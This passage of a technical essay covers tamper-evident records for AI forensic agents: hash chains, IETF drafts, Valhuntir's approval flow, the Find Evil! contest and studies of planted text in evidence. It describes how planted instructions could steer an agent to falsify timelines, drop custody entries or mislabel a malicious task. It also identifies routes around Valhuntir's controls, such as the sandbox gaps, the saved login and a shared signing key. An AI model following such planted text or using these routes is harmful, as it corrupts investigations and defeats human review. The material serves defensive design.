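Schneier and Kelsey say that nothing can protect entries written after an attacker takes control, because the attacker then decides what the machine logs. A manipulated agent is a harder case because the logging program still works correctly and its key is still secret, but it gives a valid code to any entry the agent submits. If planted text starts steering the agent at entry 200, the method protects the first 199 entries from later rewriting but doesn't show that anything changed at entry 200.

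Schneier and Kelsey also say that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted computer doesn't need their method, since it can send each entry there immediately. Most agents that run in the cloud have such a connection. Their changing keys are more useful for a responder's laptop on an isolated network, where the log may take days to reach a safe place.

### Proposed standards for agent records

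There is no agreed standard yet for applying these methods to an agent's activity log. Several people have submitted proposals to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The three described here are individual drafts, so they don't carry the IETF's endorsement. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one hash chain for each session of an agent's work, with optional signatures. The March 2026 draft expired on 29 September. It recommends storing the final hash of each session in a separate append-only system as a checkpoint. For privacy, it bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and keeps only their hashes. This suits a payment agent, Sharif's main example, better than an investigation agent. If an agent overwrites the time of jlee's first sign-in, investigators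 can use the hash to confirm a guess that the old value was 09:02, but they can't recover the value from the hash alone. The draft allows a separate store for raw data, which an investigation team would need.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) has an independent custodian keep the log. SCITT is an existing IETF design for keeping signed statements in a verifiable log. The organisation that runs the agent signs each record, and the custodian checks that the record continues the chain, stores it and returns a receipt. Of the three designs, this is the strongest against an organisation that wants to rewrite its own records. The April 2026 version, which expired on 15 October, requires a record of every "material action", such as a payment, a contract or a commitment that is hard to undo. Relabelling a scheduled task in a case system is easy to undo, so a security team should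 state that case edits count as material.

The third draft, "The evidence.* Family" (Msebenzi, 2026), defines records that anyone can check using only the records and a published key. It was still active in early December 2026 and expires on 29 January 2027. The check has three possible results: valid, invalid and unverifiable. A verifier that can't finish the check must never report "valid". The organisation running the agent signs the records, and the draft makes no claim about which model, prompt or software produced an action. Each session has its own chain, as in Sharif's draft, so deleting a whole session doesn't break any other chain. The team should therefore keep a separate list of sessions.

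### A test on records from cooperating agents

*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) describes a working system, built and tested in September 2026, for Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different organisations find each other and exchange tasks. After an exchange, the system collects the relevant records and works out how they relate, for example which request produced which file. It hashes the records and relationships into a Merkle tree and signs a receipt containing the tree's root. An investigator can later check everything offline, without access to either organisation's systems.

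When a level of the tree has an odd number of hashes, the system duplicates the last one to complete the pair. As a result, three records give the same root as the same three with the last one repeated. To distinguish the two cases, the receipt also contains a hash of the complete file.

Alshammari and colleagues ran 240 exchanges in which a small language model chose the agent's action. Half contained one of six problems, such as an agent fetching a forbidden address, and the rest were matching harmless exchanges. The verifier identified the right problem in all 120 faulty exchanges and flagged none of the harmless ones. All the signatures and roots passed. Checking was fast enough to be practical, with a median time of 1.61 milliseconds. In a separate set of 3,500 timings, the median rose from 0.46 milliseconds for 10 hashed items to 30.85 milliseconds for 1,000.

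The perfect score reflects only 12 distinct situations, because the model chose the same action in all 20 runs of each. Alshammari and colleagues wrote both the situations and the rules for recognising them, which also makes the score less impressive. More importantly for an incident record, they did not systematically alter finished traces to test whether the verifier would detect the changes, though there is good reason to expect it would because the cryptography is well established. Vela and Pellicer's automated tests do include simulated tampering with their custody chain.

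The guarantee also starts only when the system signs the receipt. Alshammari and colleagues exclude from it events that the system never captured and false records that are consistent with each other. An old receipt remains valid, so someone could substitute an earlier trace for the current one unless the investigator has an independent record of which root to expect.

### Correcting an entry without overwriting it

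In a store that never changes, a correction has to be a new entry. Suppose the team learns that FS-2's clock was four minutes slow:

| Entry | Author and time | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Analyst, 6 March, 09:10 | jlee signs in to FS-2 on 3 March at 11:15 |
| 57 | Analyst, 7 March, 14:20 | Corrects entry 12. The time was 11:19, because FS-2's clock was four minutes slow. |

A program can read the entries in order and display an ordinary timeline with the sign-in at 11:19, so analysts don't have to read the log itself. To remove an event, an analyst adds an entry that withdraws it and gives the reason. Xing and colleagues handle deleted conversations similarly, replacing the conversation's hash with one that records the deletion and still commits to the earlier state.

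The same program can stop at any entry and show the case as it stood then. This would help an organisation that has to show a data protection authority when it became aware of a breach. The organisation could show what the timeline contained on 6 March and support this with a checkpoint from that day.

If a manipulated agent moves jlee's first sign-in to 5 March, the log records the change as another correction and keeps the original time. However, an analyst who sees only the current timeline will read the wrong date. The display should show the old value beside the new one, at least for times and for any change made by an agent. The team also has to protect the display program, because a fault there can hide an entry even when the log passes every check.

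### When the law requires erasure

A permanent record can conflict with privacy law. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people have a right in some circumstances to have an organisation erase their personal data. Incident records contain a lot of this data, including usernames, home addresses and copies of stolen files. A compliance-mode lock prevents erasure until it expires, and deleting an entry breaks a hash chain.

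Article 17 itself removes part of the conflict, because it doesn't apply where an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or to bring or defend a legal claim. That exception would probably cover jlee's sign-ins while customers might sue over the theft. It would be harder to justify keeping every stolen customer file for ten years just because someone chose a ten-year lock. Shorter locks that the team extends when necessary are safer.

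The team can also keep personal data out of the permanent part of the record by putting only a hash of each item in the chain and keeping the item itself in a separate store that allows erasure. The chain still passes its checks after an erasure. A plain hash isn't enough, though, because anyone could hash a list of employees' usernames and see which one matches. The team should add a long random number to each item before hashing it, and erase the number along with the item.

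The team can also encrypt each person's data with a different key and destroy that key when it has to erase the data. This works even in locked storage. The encrypted file remains, so the method fails if a copy of the key survives or someone breaks the encryption while the file exists.

Two of the IETF drafts describe how to keep a hash chain verifiable after data is erased from it. In Emirdag's design, the chain depends only on a hash of each record's contents, so a custodian can still verify it after the contents are removed. Sharif's design replaces the erased record with a "tombstone" that gives the date and reason for the deletion. The tombstone's hash doesn't match the one in the next record, so the tombstone also carries the original record's hash, and the verifier accepts the mismatch.

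That exception creates a weakness, because the chain covers the original record but not the text of the tombstone. Anyone who can rewrite the log file can make a record look as if it was deleted for privacy, with any date and reason, and the chain will still pass. An intruder could also plant text that presents the destruction of evidence to the agent as a routine privacy request. The agent should therefore have no power to erase records or destroy keys. A person should approve each erasure and add a new entry with the date, the legal basis and their name, so that the chain and the next checkpoint cover the erasure too.

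## Separate write paths and the agents built around them

An append-only store keeps every entry it accepts, including a false one from an agent that followed an intruder's instructions. A team can reduce this risk by limiting what the agent may write. An agent that can be manipulated through the evidence should not control the record of that evidence. The agent that reads jlee's sign-ins can still report what it found, but a different program should write the custody log, and a person should decide what enters the timeline. This requires a separate write path, a route into the record that the agent can neither use nor imitate.

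### Rules from bookkeeping

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), Clark and Wilson argued that military computer security concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error. They based their integrity model on two accounting practices that predate computers. Bookkeepers wrote in ink and corrected mistakes with new entries, so nobody could erase an old one unnoticed. Companies also had different employees authorise an order, record its delivery and approve the payment, so a false purchase required several people to conspire.

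Clark and Wilson turned these practices into rules for a computer system:

- Only certified procedures may change protected data.
- The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which data.
- Whoever certifies a procedure may not run it.
- Each procedure writes enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.
- A procedure that takes untrusted input must either turn it into a valid change or reject it, whatever the input contains.

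The list of users, procedures and data would have protected Tymshare's billing file. The customer had no right to change billing data through the compiler, so the system would have refused the change. The list is less help against text planted by an intruder, because the agent works on behalf of the analyst, who is on the list even though the intruder is not.

The rule on untrusted input fits an investigation agent better. Anything a language model writes after reading an intruder's text is untrusted, so the procedure that adds entries to the timeline has to cope with any request the agent might make. A program can check the form of an entry by requiring a date, an account name and a source, and it can keep the old value whenever someone enters a new one. But 02:00 on 5 March is a valid time, so a check on form won't reveal that jlee first signed in on 3 March. Clark and Wilson's model includes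 a separate check for this, similar to an audit that compares the books with the stock. For a timeline, someone has to compare the entries with the source logs.

### Instructions and missing tools

A builder can tell an agent never to modify evidence, or leave out every tool that could modify it. The SANS contest Find Evil! required entrants to state which protection they used. According to the rules in Mentra Talent Events' *FIND EVIL!*, entrants who relied on the prompt had to document what happened when the model didn't follow it. The organisers considered it soundest to give the agent narrow functions, such as one that extracts a timeline from a disk's file table, instead of a general command line, though they warned that this was the most work. The agent then can't run a destructive command because the server doesn't have one.

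The project description of *VERDICT*, a forensic agent, contrasts it with the baseline version of Protocol SIFT. The baseline's prompt instructed the model never to modify evidence, but the model had a shell that could do so. VERDICT has no shell and no tool for writing to evidence. It opens evidence files in read-only mode and saves its output in a different folder.

The difference matters because planted text can override an instruction but can't make a model use a tool that doesn't exist. In Shah's tests, Llama 3.3 70B sometimes ran planted commands even when told only to report.

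The agent must have no access to the tool through any connection, including other MCP servers connected to the same application. Tenet's agent read the firewall's logs through one connection and changed settings through another. Permissions in the case system are a second safeguard. An agent needs CrowdStrike's "Cases: WRITE" permission to create a case in Falcon, so a customer can withhold that permission from the agent and give it to another program.

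### Entries that the system writes itself

Removing an agent's tools can prevent harmful actions, but it can't ensure that the agent performs required ones. In the invented case, the agent copied WS-14's memory but never made the custody entry. In a better design, the component that opens an item also writes the custody entry. The entry is then system-witnessed, meaning it comes from the component that carried out the action rather than the agent that requested it.

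Suppose the agent can reach the memory image only through an evidence server. When the agent asks to open the image, the server first writes a log entry, then runs the forensic tool, then records the result. The agent can't skip the entry because the server writes it. The server writes the entry before opening the image because a crash between the two steps could otherwise leave an access with no record. For the same reason, the server should refuse to open anything when it can't write to the log.

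Even a system-witnessed entry may contain something that only the agent can supply:

| Part of the custody entry | Source |
|---|---|
| Item and hash | The evidence server reads the file and computes the hash |
| Time | The server's clock |
| Account that made the request | The server's login check |
| Command and result | The server runs the command |
| Reason for opening the item | The agent's own statement |

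ISO/IEC 27037 calls for recording the reason when someone takes an item out of storage, so the record needs a field for it, but a reviewer should read the entry as the agent's claim. The account name is useful only if each agent has its own account. Corelight's *Security strategy for the next Log4Shell* recommends limiting the permissions of service accounts and not sharing the accounts between agents. It also calls for audit logging that keeps working when an agent changes its own code, which means the logging program has to run somewhere the agent can't write.

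A log can be tamper-evident without being system-witnessed. *MCP Servers & Tool Surface*, the tool inventory of a forensic agent, lists a tool that appends a record to a hash-chained log. The chain can show that nobody has changed the record since it was written, but if the agent calls the tool and supplies the text, the record is still only the agent's account of what happened.

### How Valhuntir separates drafts from approved findings

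Valhuntir (formerly AIIR), a forensic platform from AppliedIR, combines several of these ideas. It connects a model to the SIFT Workstation's tools through MCP. The SANS Institute uses it in FOR508, an advanced incident response course. Lemon (2026), in *SANS Institute Workshop*, describes a session from the course in which participants direct an agent through a simulated investigation and approve or reject each finding before it enters the case.

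The process has six steps:

1. The agent runs a forensic tool through a server, and the server logs the call with a unique ID.
2. The agent submits a finding with the relevant output and that ID. The server looks for the ID in its logs and checks that the team has registered the source file as evidence.
3. The finding enters the case as a draft. Timeline events also start as drafts.
4. A human examiner reviews the draft and approves it with a password.
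5. The system signs the approved text and stores the signature outside the case folder.
6. When someone generates a report, the system compares the approved items with the stored signatures and adds a warning about any mismatch.

AppliedIR's *MCP Reference* lists up to 100 tools for the agent, and none of them approves anything. Approval happens in a browser or through a command-line program. According to AppliedIR's *CLI Reference*, this program also rejects findings, locks the evidence folder and checks signatures, and the agent can't call it. The program reads the password directly from the terminal, so other software can't simply pass one in.

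The signature depends on the password. AppliedIR's *Security Model*, which still uses the name AIIR, describes a calculation in two stages:

*K* = PBKDF2(*password*, *salt*)

*signature* = HMAC(*K*, *approved text*)

PBKDF2 turns the password and a stored value, the salt, into a key. It repeats its calculation 600,000 times to slow down password guessing. HMAC then uses the key to compute an authentication code for the text, as in Schneier and Kelsey's logs, so an agent without the key can't sign a changed version. The signed text is the observation and interpretation for a finding, and the description for a timeline event.

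The comparison in step 6 detects both approved findings with no signature and signatures with no approved finding. If someone deletes the approved FS-2 sign-in from the case folder, its signature remains elsewhere, so the comparison shows that the finding is missing.

Valhuntir also ranks each finding by who witnessed its source:

| Rank | Source of the finding | AppliedIR's description |
|---|---|---|
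| MCP | A tool server's log of the call | System-witnessed |
| HOOK | Claude Code's log of a shell command | Framework-witnessed |
| SHELL | Commands that the agent lists itself | Self-reported |
| NONE | No record | Rejected |

"HOOK" refers to a small program that Claude Code runs automatically after each command. Its record is weaker than a separate server's log because it depends on the same application that runs the agent. Accepting self-reported commands is a compromise, since some useful work happens outside the tool servers, but the examiner can at least see from the rank that these commands need closer checking.

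AppliedIR expects the examiner to do much of the work. It warns in its *User Guide* that simply telling Valhuntir to "Find Evil" will probably produce hallucinations instead of meaningful results. Lee gave Protocol SIFT the same request on stage. AppliedIR wants the agent to show the examiner the actual log entry before recording a finding, and it wants the examiner to formally approve the finding afterwards.

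### What Valhuntir does to the five tamperings

Suppose an examiner has approved the timeline and the analyst's note in the invented case before planted text begins to steer the agent.

| What the agent attempts | What happens in Valhuntir |
|---|---|
| Move the first sign-in to 5 March | No listed tool edits an approved event, but the signed text does not include a separate time field |
| Delete the FS-2 sign-in | No listed tool deletes events, and a leftover signature would reveal the loss |
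| Label the task a vendor update | The label remains a draft until a person approves it |
| Rewrite the analyst's note | No listed tool edits an approved finding, and changed text fails the signature check |
| Leave out the custody entry | The server logs the call, provided that the agent used a server |

This is much better than giving the agent ordinary write access to a case. The first row is the weakest. If someone changed the time of an approved event without changing its description, the signature would still match unless the description repeated the time. Valhuntir also compares a hash of each item in the findings file with one in the approvals file, which may catch the change if the hash covers the time. But both files are in the case folder, so anyone who could rewrite one could probably rewrite the other. AppliedIR could fix this by signing the whole event, including its time, host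 and account.

Catching the false label depends entirely on the examiner. AppliedIR's *Architecture* describes human review as the main defence against planted instructions and says the other defences can't stop a well-crafted instruction from influencing the model's analysis. The agent's tools include reminders not to obey text in evidence, but these reminders are also instructions and have the weaknesses already described.

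### Routes around the approval step

The agent's listed tools are only one way to change a file. When Claude Code runs the agent, AppliedIR adds a sandbox, which confines shell commands to certain folders, and 41 rules that block direct access to case data and other protected files. But the tool servers run outside the sandbox and can write case data, because they have to save the agent's drafts.

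One of these servers lets the agent run forensic programs on the SIFT Workstation. It allows any command that is not on a list of destructive ones, so Hardy's objection to lists of forbidden names applies here too. The server also blocks some risky options and protects case folders from deletion, but AppliedIR does not list a general ban on writing to those folders. The equivalent Windows server is stricter and runs only the 31 programs in its catalogue.

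Valhuntir also makes the findings and timeline files read-only after each write. AppliedIR calls this "a speed bump, not a wall", because the process running the model can restore write permission. AppliedIR describes the signatures as the only cryptographic guarantee and expects teams to run the whole system on an isolated network. A team that wanted stronger separation could run the approval service under its own account on another machine and let the agent's machine send it only drafts.

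The remote set-up has another gap. If Claude Code runs on an analyst's laptop, it may be able to use the analyst's saved login to open a command line on the workstation, outside every MCP control. The password still protects approvals, but not other files. AppliedIR suggests a login that a person must confirm each time, or a client such as Claude Desktop that can reach the workstation only through MCP. Such a client doesn't get the sandbox or the 41 rules, but it doesn't need them because it has no shell.

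When an examiner logs in through the browser, the server sends the browser a random number, and the browser returns HMAC(*K*, *number*) to show that the examiner knows the password. The password never leaves the browser, but the server needs *K* to check the answer. If the same key signs findings and a tool server can read it, a manipulated agent might be able to forge an approval without learning the password. Having the browser sign findings with a key that the workstation never holds would be safer, and a team should find out which arrangement its version uses.

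HMAC is also awkward in court. The same key creates and checks each code, so an opposing expert can't verify a finding without the examiner's help. Changing the password re-signs every entry, so the code doesn't prove when the examiner gave approval. A digital signature from a hardware token would let anyone verify the finding with a public key, and a trusted timestamp would establish its date.

### What the signatures leave out

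Signatures cover only approved findings and timeline events. The agent can mark tasks as complete and set the case's severity, dates and scope without a signature. In the invented case, a steered agent could set the incident's start date to 5 March in the case details while the approved timeline correctly gave 3 March. Valhuntir classifies some tools as "CONFIRM", including those that start a case, register evidence or import another examiner's work. The label only adds advice to the tool's description that the model should ask the examiner first, and the server does not require proof that it did.

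Imported work can also replace drafts. When two examiners merge their cases, Valhuntir keeps whichever version has the later modification time. It protects approved findings from replacement, but an older draft may disappear before anyone reviews it.

The final report is a more serious gap. Valhuntir checks the approved findings against the signatures, then gives them to the model, which writes and saves the narrative. An examiner could approve all five events in the invented case and still receive a report that omits FS-2. The people who decide whether to notify customers may read only that report. A person should compare the finished text with the approved findings, and the team should store the approved version somewhere the agent can't replace it.

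Valhuntir also doesn't appear to hash-chain its audit logs. Each tool server writes its own file, and AppliedIR describes numbered entries but no hash that links one to the next. Deleting an entry from the middle leaves a gap in the numbering, but deleting the last few entries of the day doesn't. Claude Code's log includes hashes of individual commands, but these don't reveal a removed entry. Sending each entry immediately to a write-once store would fix this without changing how the agent works.

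The agent can also write to these logs on purpose, using tools AppliedIR provides for recording its reasoning, its actions and commands it ran elsewhere. These notes can help a reviewer, but they mix the agent's statements with the servers' observations. The server logs only the call to the note-taking tool directly, not the events the note describes. A finding that cites such a note should therefore rank as self-reported, but AppliedIR's description doesn't say whether it does. Keeping the two kinds of entry in separate files would make it harder to mistake the agent's statements for the servers' observations.

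### The Find Evil! contest

Find Evil! tested many agents with similar protections. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) reports that 4,413 people registered, 291 teams or individuals submitted working code, and 123 submissions qualified for judging. Ninety practising incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations, about 14 for each qualifying entry.

SANS Institute's *The tools are free. The code is open. The excuse is gone* describes three rounds of judging. Judges first ran the agents on real case data. They then tried to make the agents alter the systems under investigation. Finally, they ran the finalists again on evidence the teams had never seen and traced findings back to the original data. Nobody had a standard way to grade an autonomous investigation, so the judges devised their own checks. According to the SANS Institute, several wrote programs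 to test the entries.

Almost all of the 123 entries blocked attempts to alter evidence. Most did it in code, with read-only access and no general command line. The fifth-placed entry, Protocol SIFT++, refused all 14 destructive attempts in testing, and the evidence's hash was unchanged afterwards.

Code that rejects a certain kind of command will normally reject it every time, so the variety of attempts among the 14 trials matters more than their number. If each refusal were instead a matter of chance, the true failure rate could be as high as about 23% (at 95% confidence). The fourth-placed entry, FindEvil, shows that code can have gaps too. Its builders check the program's source code for anything that could write to evidence and run 102 security tests, but they still found two flaws in their own protections during development. They fixed both and published the changes.

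SANS lists three kinds of attack by the judges: direct tampering, path traversal (a file name that leads outside the permitted folder) and command injection (input that tricks a program into running a command). It does not mention instructions hidden in the evidence. In the closest test, TRUDI, which came second, received a briefing that contained planted indicators of an attack. It searched for them, found nothing and rejected the briefing. That is a good result, but the agent could disprove this false lead with an ordinary search. A log could instead contain a hidden instruction to leave something out, which may give the agent nothing to disprove.

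### Mulder's rule for citing evidence

The winning agent, Mulder, prevents one kind of false finding particularly well. Its builder, Caleb Evans, disabled all of Claude Code's built-in tools, including the shell and file reading and writing. According to Evans's *mulder* (2026), the agent can act only through a set of more than 140 narrow operations, and each operation goes into an append-only log with a hash of its output.

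Every finding must cite the ID of at least one logged call. Suppose the agent reports that jlee signed in to FS-2 at 11:15 and cites call 212. Mulder's server looks for call 212 in the log and rejects the finding if the call isn't there, so the agent can't support a finding with a forensic test that never took place. The rule also helps a reviewer, who can go straight to call 212 instead of searching the whole log. In one run that SANS describes, Mulder made 773 calls on 120 GB of evidence from 11 computers.

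Planted text, however, reaches the agent through genuine tool calls. If the agent reads WS-14's scheduled tasks, finds an instruction there and labels the task a vendor update, it can cite the call that returned the instruction. Mulder's rule checks that the call happened, but not that its output supports the label. A separate project, *witness*, also checks whether the cited output contains what the finding states.

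### Whether fabrication is a solved problem

SANS calls the contestants' protections "a solved-problem milestone for the field" and considers fabrication effectively ruled out. This assessment is reasonable for one narrow problem. An agent with read-only access and no shell has no obvious way to change a disk image, and a server that checks citations can stop it from inventing a tool call. Both protections improve on Protocol SIFT's original prompt.

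The claim is too broad if it includes false findings. Evans ran Mulder three times with each of several models on a public data-theft case that has a 20-item answer key from NIST. In the median run with Claude Opus 4.6, Mulder stated the exact fact for 45% of items and found at least related evidence for 95%. Its false-positive rate, which counts claims that the answer key contradicts, was 10%. The rate was 20% with each of two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5. These errors occurred without planted instructions. In the contest, one judge reported that Mulder found 119 of 143 signs of compromise on a test disk.

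The claim also has little bearing on notes and timelines. Read-only evidence would not have prevented any of the five tamperings in the invented case, because all of them affect what the team writes about the evidence. WS-14's disk image could have the same hash before and after the agent deleted the FS-2 sign-in from the timeline. The SANS Institute planned to judge entries on autonomy, accuracy, hallucinations, protections, audit trails and documentation. A good audit trail would help an investigator find a false edit, but none of these criteria directly measures whether planted text can change a case record.

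Several winners check their own findings, which might catch some manipulation. Protocol SIFT++ has a second agent, the "Skeptic", that reruns tools to try to disprove the first agent's conclusions, and it withdrew a previously confirmed claim about a hidden malicious program. This helps against ordinary mistakes but is less certain to work against planted text, because rerunning the same tool on the same evidence gives the Skeptic the same text to read. All five winners are open source, so researchers could test this by planting instructions in the evidence and comparing the resulting case records.

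### What full separation gives up

An agent is safest when it can't write to the case at all. According to Cyber Triage's *SANS vs SKL DFIR AI Frameworks*, the first MCP releases of this commercial investigation tool were read-only, so the original data never changed and everything the AI produced stayed in the separate AI application.

This protects existing entries completely, but it leaves the agent's work outside the case. An analyst who wants to keep a useful result has to copy it by hand, and the case system may record it under the analyst's name. Anything the analyst doesn't copy is missing from the record and stays in a chat that the next shift may never see.

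Version 3.18 of Cyber Triage allows its agent limited writing. The agent can add context to an item, known as enrichment, and score whether the item is relevant to the case. Cyber Triage marks anything the AI generates with "[AI]" and tells investigators to validate it. The label addresses a problem described in Cyber Triage's *dfir ai 2026 challenge winners*. Judges in the company's competition for AI-assisted investigations found it hard to tell the AI's work from that of the underlying tools.

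Planted text can still influence the agent's scores. If the agent scores WS-14's scheduled task as irrelevant, the task itself is unchanged, but an analyst who starts with the highest scores may never open it. The limited permissions make this error easier to recover from, because the evidence remains and the label shows where the score came from. Version 4.0 will also automatically summarise each computer and suggest repairs, again with labels.

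A reasonable compromise is to let the agent add labelled entries freely but require a person's approval to change a time, remove an event, edit someone else's note or close a case. At two minutes each, reviewing all 400 of the agent's weekly edits in the earlier example would take more than 13 hours. If a quarter of them need approval, reviewing only those would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. Nobody would check the other 300 before colleagues read them, so the case system has to keep the label attached wherever those entries appear, including in exports and summaries.

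## False and missing entries that an intact log does not reveal

If a log matches its last checkpoint, nobody has changed the entries that the checkpoint covers. To trust the record, readers also need the entries to have been true when someone wrote them and the team to have made every entry its rules required. Hashes and signatures cannot show whether an entry was true or whether a required entry was never made.

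In tests on cooperating agents, Alshammari and colleagues ran both their full verifier and a version that checked only signatures and hashes. The reduced version passed all 240 traces, including the 120 faulty ones. Those results were correct, because nobody had altered the traces, but an investigator could not use them to tell the faulty exchanges from the harmless ones.

### A false label that passes every check

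In the invented case, planted text leads the agent to label the scheduled task on WS-14 a vendor update. Suppose the team uses all the protections described so far, and a busy examiner approves the label.

| Check | Result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence server's log | The agent did read the task | The tool call took place |
| Citation rule | The entry cites that call | The agent did not invent its source |
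| Examiner's signature | Matches | This is the text the examiner approved |
| Hash chain and checkpoint | Match | Nobody has changed the entry since the checkpoint |

Every result is correct, but the task still runs the intruder's program. The log's protections also preserve the incorrect label, and the signature may make colleagues more likely to believe it. Anyone can add a correction, but they first need a reason to doubt the label.

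### Citations that do not support a finding

A citation helps reviewers only if they can tell which record it refers to. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, tested what happens when that link is missing. They took 64 actions from saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. In one, an agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number on it. The agent gave its source as "in-3", its own label for one of its inputs, and a separate table shows that in-3 was the bill.

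Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as investigators. They had to identify the earlier records that contained the account number, and then the ones among them that the agent had cited. The set of cited records is

*J* = *H* ∩ {*m(b)* : *b* ∈ *B*}

*H* is the set of earlier records that contain the value, *B* is the set of labels the agent cited, and *m* is the table that maps each label to a record. The symbol ∩ gives the records that are in both sets. In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could work out *J* without the table, so an investigator without it should have declined to answer.

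| Model | Had the table | Rightly declined | Supported answer | Unsupported answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 |
| Sonnet | No | 2 | 0 | 26 |
| Sonnet | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 |

Luna's other two answers with the table were wrong in other ways. Of Sonnet's 26 unsupported answers, 22 were guesses that matched the complete record, so a test that counted only right answers would have scored them as successes. In an investigation, though, an opposing expert will ask how the investigator knew, and an intruder can plant a plausible decoy that makes such guesses wrong.

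Agreement between the two models was not a safeguard either, because in 11 cases both made the same unsupported guess, which happened to be right. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels handled all 64 cases correctly. Without the table, the program returned no answer only in the 28 cases that required the table.

Yun and colleagues used only one simulated environment and took one answer per model in each condition. They also deliberately removed the table that links each call ID to the stored output, so their results don't show how often real case files lack one. But the problem is easy to fix, so teams should include the table when they export a case.

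### Re-checking claims with ordinary programs

A deterministic check is a program that always gives the same result for the same input. It can compare an entry with the raw output of a forensic tool, and it doesn't follow instructions in the text it searches. If the timeline lists jlee's first sign-in at 02:00 on 5 March but the cited log shows 09:02 on 3 March, the program flags the difference.

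Programs can also test whether entries fit together. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for business documents, gives the example of checking that the lines of an invoice add up to its total. It argues that such checks are valuable because they don't share the blind spots of the model that wrote the answer. For a timeline, a program could flag a supposed first sign-in that comes after other events attributed to the same intruder. The moved sign-in would fail this test too.

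A contest entry called *find-evil* adds a program to Protocol SIFT that extracts addresses and domain names from raw tool output, so that the agent doesn't have to pick them out of a 50,000-line file. On a compromised machine from SANS's sample data, the agent saw only internal network connections and concluded that the intruder had no outside control server. The program then found an outside domain in the text of a command, and the agent corrected its finding. The domain wasn't in the list of connections because the machine had reached it through the company's proxy. This is one builder's account of one case, with no measured error rate. The agent also compared the program's output with its finding itself, and a steered agent might ignore a mismatch. It would be safer for a separate program to make the comparison and write the result to the record.

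"Vendor update" is harder to check because it is a judgement, and no log contains it. The team can break the label into facts a program can test: which file the task runs, which account created the task, and whether the file carries the vendor's valid digital signature. The case system can then reject the label if the signature is missing. This would probably catch the false label on WS-14. It would fail if the intruder's task ran a legitimate, signed program with harmful instructions. In that case, someone would have to read the whole command.

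The raw output may be wrong too. In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026), small open-weight models investigated threats using four detectors. The models' accuracy fell sharply when one detector was corrupted. Checking the detectors' output against evidence they could not influence restored most of the lost accuracy, but any errors in that evidence carried over into the results.

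### A second agent that tries to refute findings

Some systems have a second agent, such as the Skeptic in Protocol SIFT++, that tries to disprove the first agent's conclusions. But to test the label on WS-14's task, the second agent has to read the same planted text that misled the first. Breitinger and colleagues, citing an earlier benchmark, warn that a model acting as judge is as vulnerable as the agent it judges.

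The second agent may be more vulnerable to planted text than the first. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tested five small open models that summarised security logs. Planted text succeeded in 16.1% of 2,250 runs overall, but in 60.4% of runs where the model searched a batch of only ten log entries, one of them planted. In some of the larger batches, the search step never passed the planted entry to the model. An agent checking a single finding will usually read only a few records, and it will look for the ones most likely to contain the planted text.

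A second agent may also give too much credit to the first one's conclusion. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models program code to check for security flaws, along with notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Across eleven model configurations and 16,572 audits, the models handled two kinds of false note very differently:

- A **false assurance** that a safety check existed lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations.
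- A **false alarm** that a safety check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

"Vendor update" is reassuring, so a second agent may well accept it without checking. Liu and Gao studied code, not incident records, but the task is similar because a model has to decide whether to believe a reassuring statement that it could check.

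Verifying each claim in a separate call and then showing the auditing model which ones had failed worked better than telling the models to be sceptical, which did not reliably help. In a test on 300 new pairs of flawed and corrected functions, this method raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. The gain for another model was about half as large and not statistically significant. An investigation team could do something similar by hiding the first agent's label from the second and asking the second narrow questions, such as which program the task runs. If a separate program supplies the answers as short fields, the second agent needn't read the planted text, but it may then miss a clue in that text.

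### How a team can notice a missing entry

All these checks start from an entry that exists. To find one that doesn't, the team needs some independent reason to expect it.

**Sequence numbers** are the simplest way to establish which entries a log should contain. If the evidence server numbers its entries and number 17 is absent, an entry was lost or removed. The server has to assign the numbers, because an agent that numbered its own entries could skip an action without leaving a gap. Even then, numbering can't reveal an action that never reached the server, since the next entry takes the next number.

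A **heartbeat** is an entry that the logging program writes at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened. If one is due every minute and none arrives between 14:20 and 14:31, the program was probably down or cut off, and the team can't treat the lack of entries as proof that nobody opened any evidence. If each heartbeat includes the latest sequence number and goes to a separate system, it also reveals whether entries were removed from the end of the log. But heartbeats continue as normal when an agent skips a custody entry, so they don't reveal the omission.

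A team can also list the records that should accompany each item. Alshammari and colleagues' verifier uses such lists. To check whether an agent fetched a forbidden address, for instance, it needs records of the address, the attempt to fetch it and the response. If the trace is intact but lacks sufficient evidence, the verifier returns "inconclusive" instead of a pass. A similar rule could require a collection entry and a hash for every memory image. In the invented case, this would expose the missing custody entry as soon as WS-14's image appeared in storage.

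### Forty-two reads and forty-one entries

Comparing counts from two independent systems can reveal omissions that neither would show alone. Suppose the storage system recorded 42 reads of evidence on 6 March, while the custody log has 41 entries for the same day. The team breaks the totals down by item:

| Item | Reads in storage log | Entries in custody log |
|---|---|---|
| WS-14 disk image | 19 | 19 |
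| WS-14 memory image | 8 | 7 |
| FS-2 log export | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 42 | 41 |

The team first checks that both systems use the same time zone and count reads the same way. A program may fetch a large image in hundreds of pieces, so the team counts each opening of a file as one read. It then matches the eight reads of the memory image to the seven entries by time and account. One read, made at 14:26 by the agent's account, has no matching entry.

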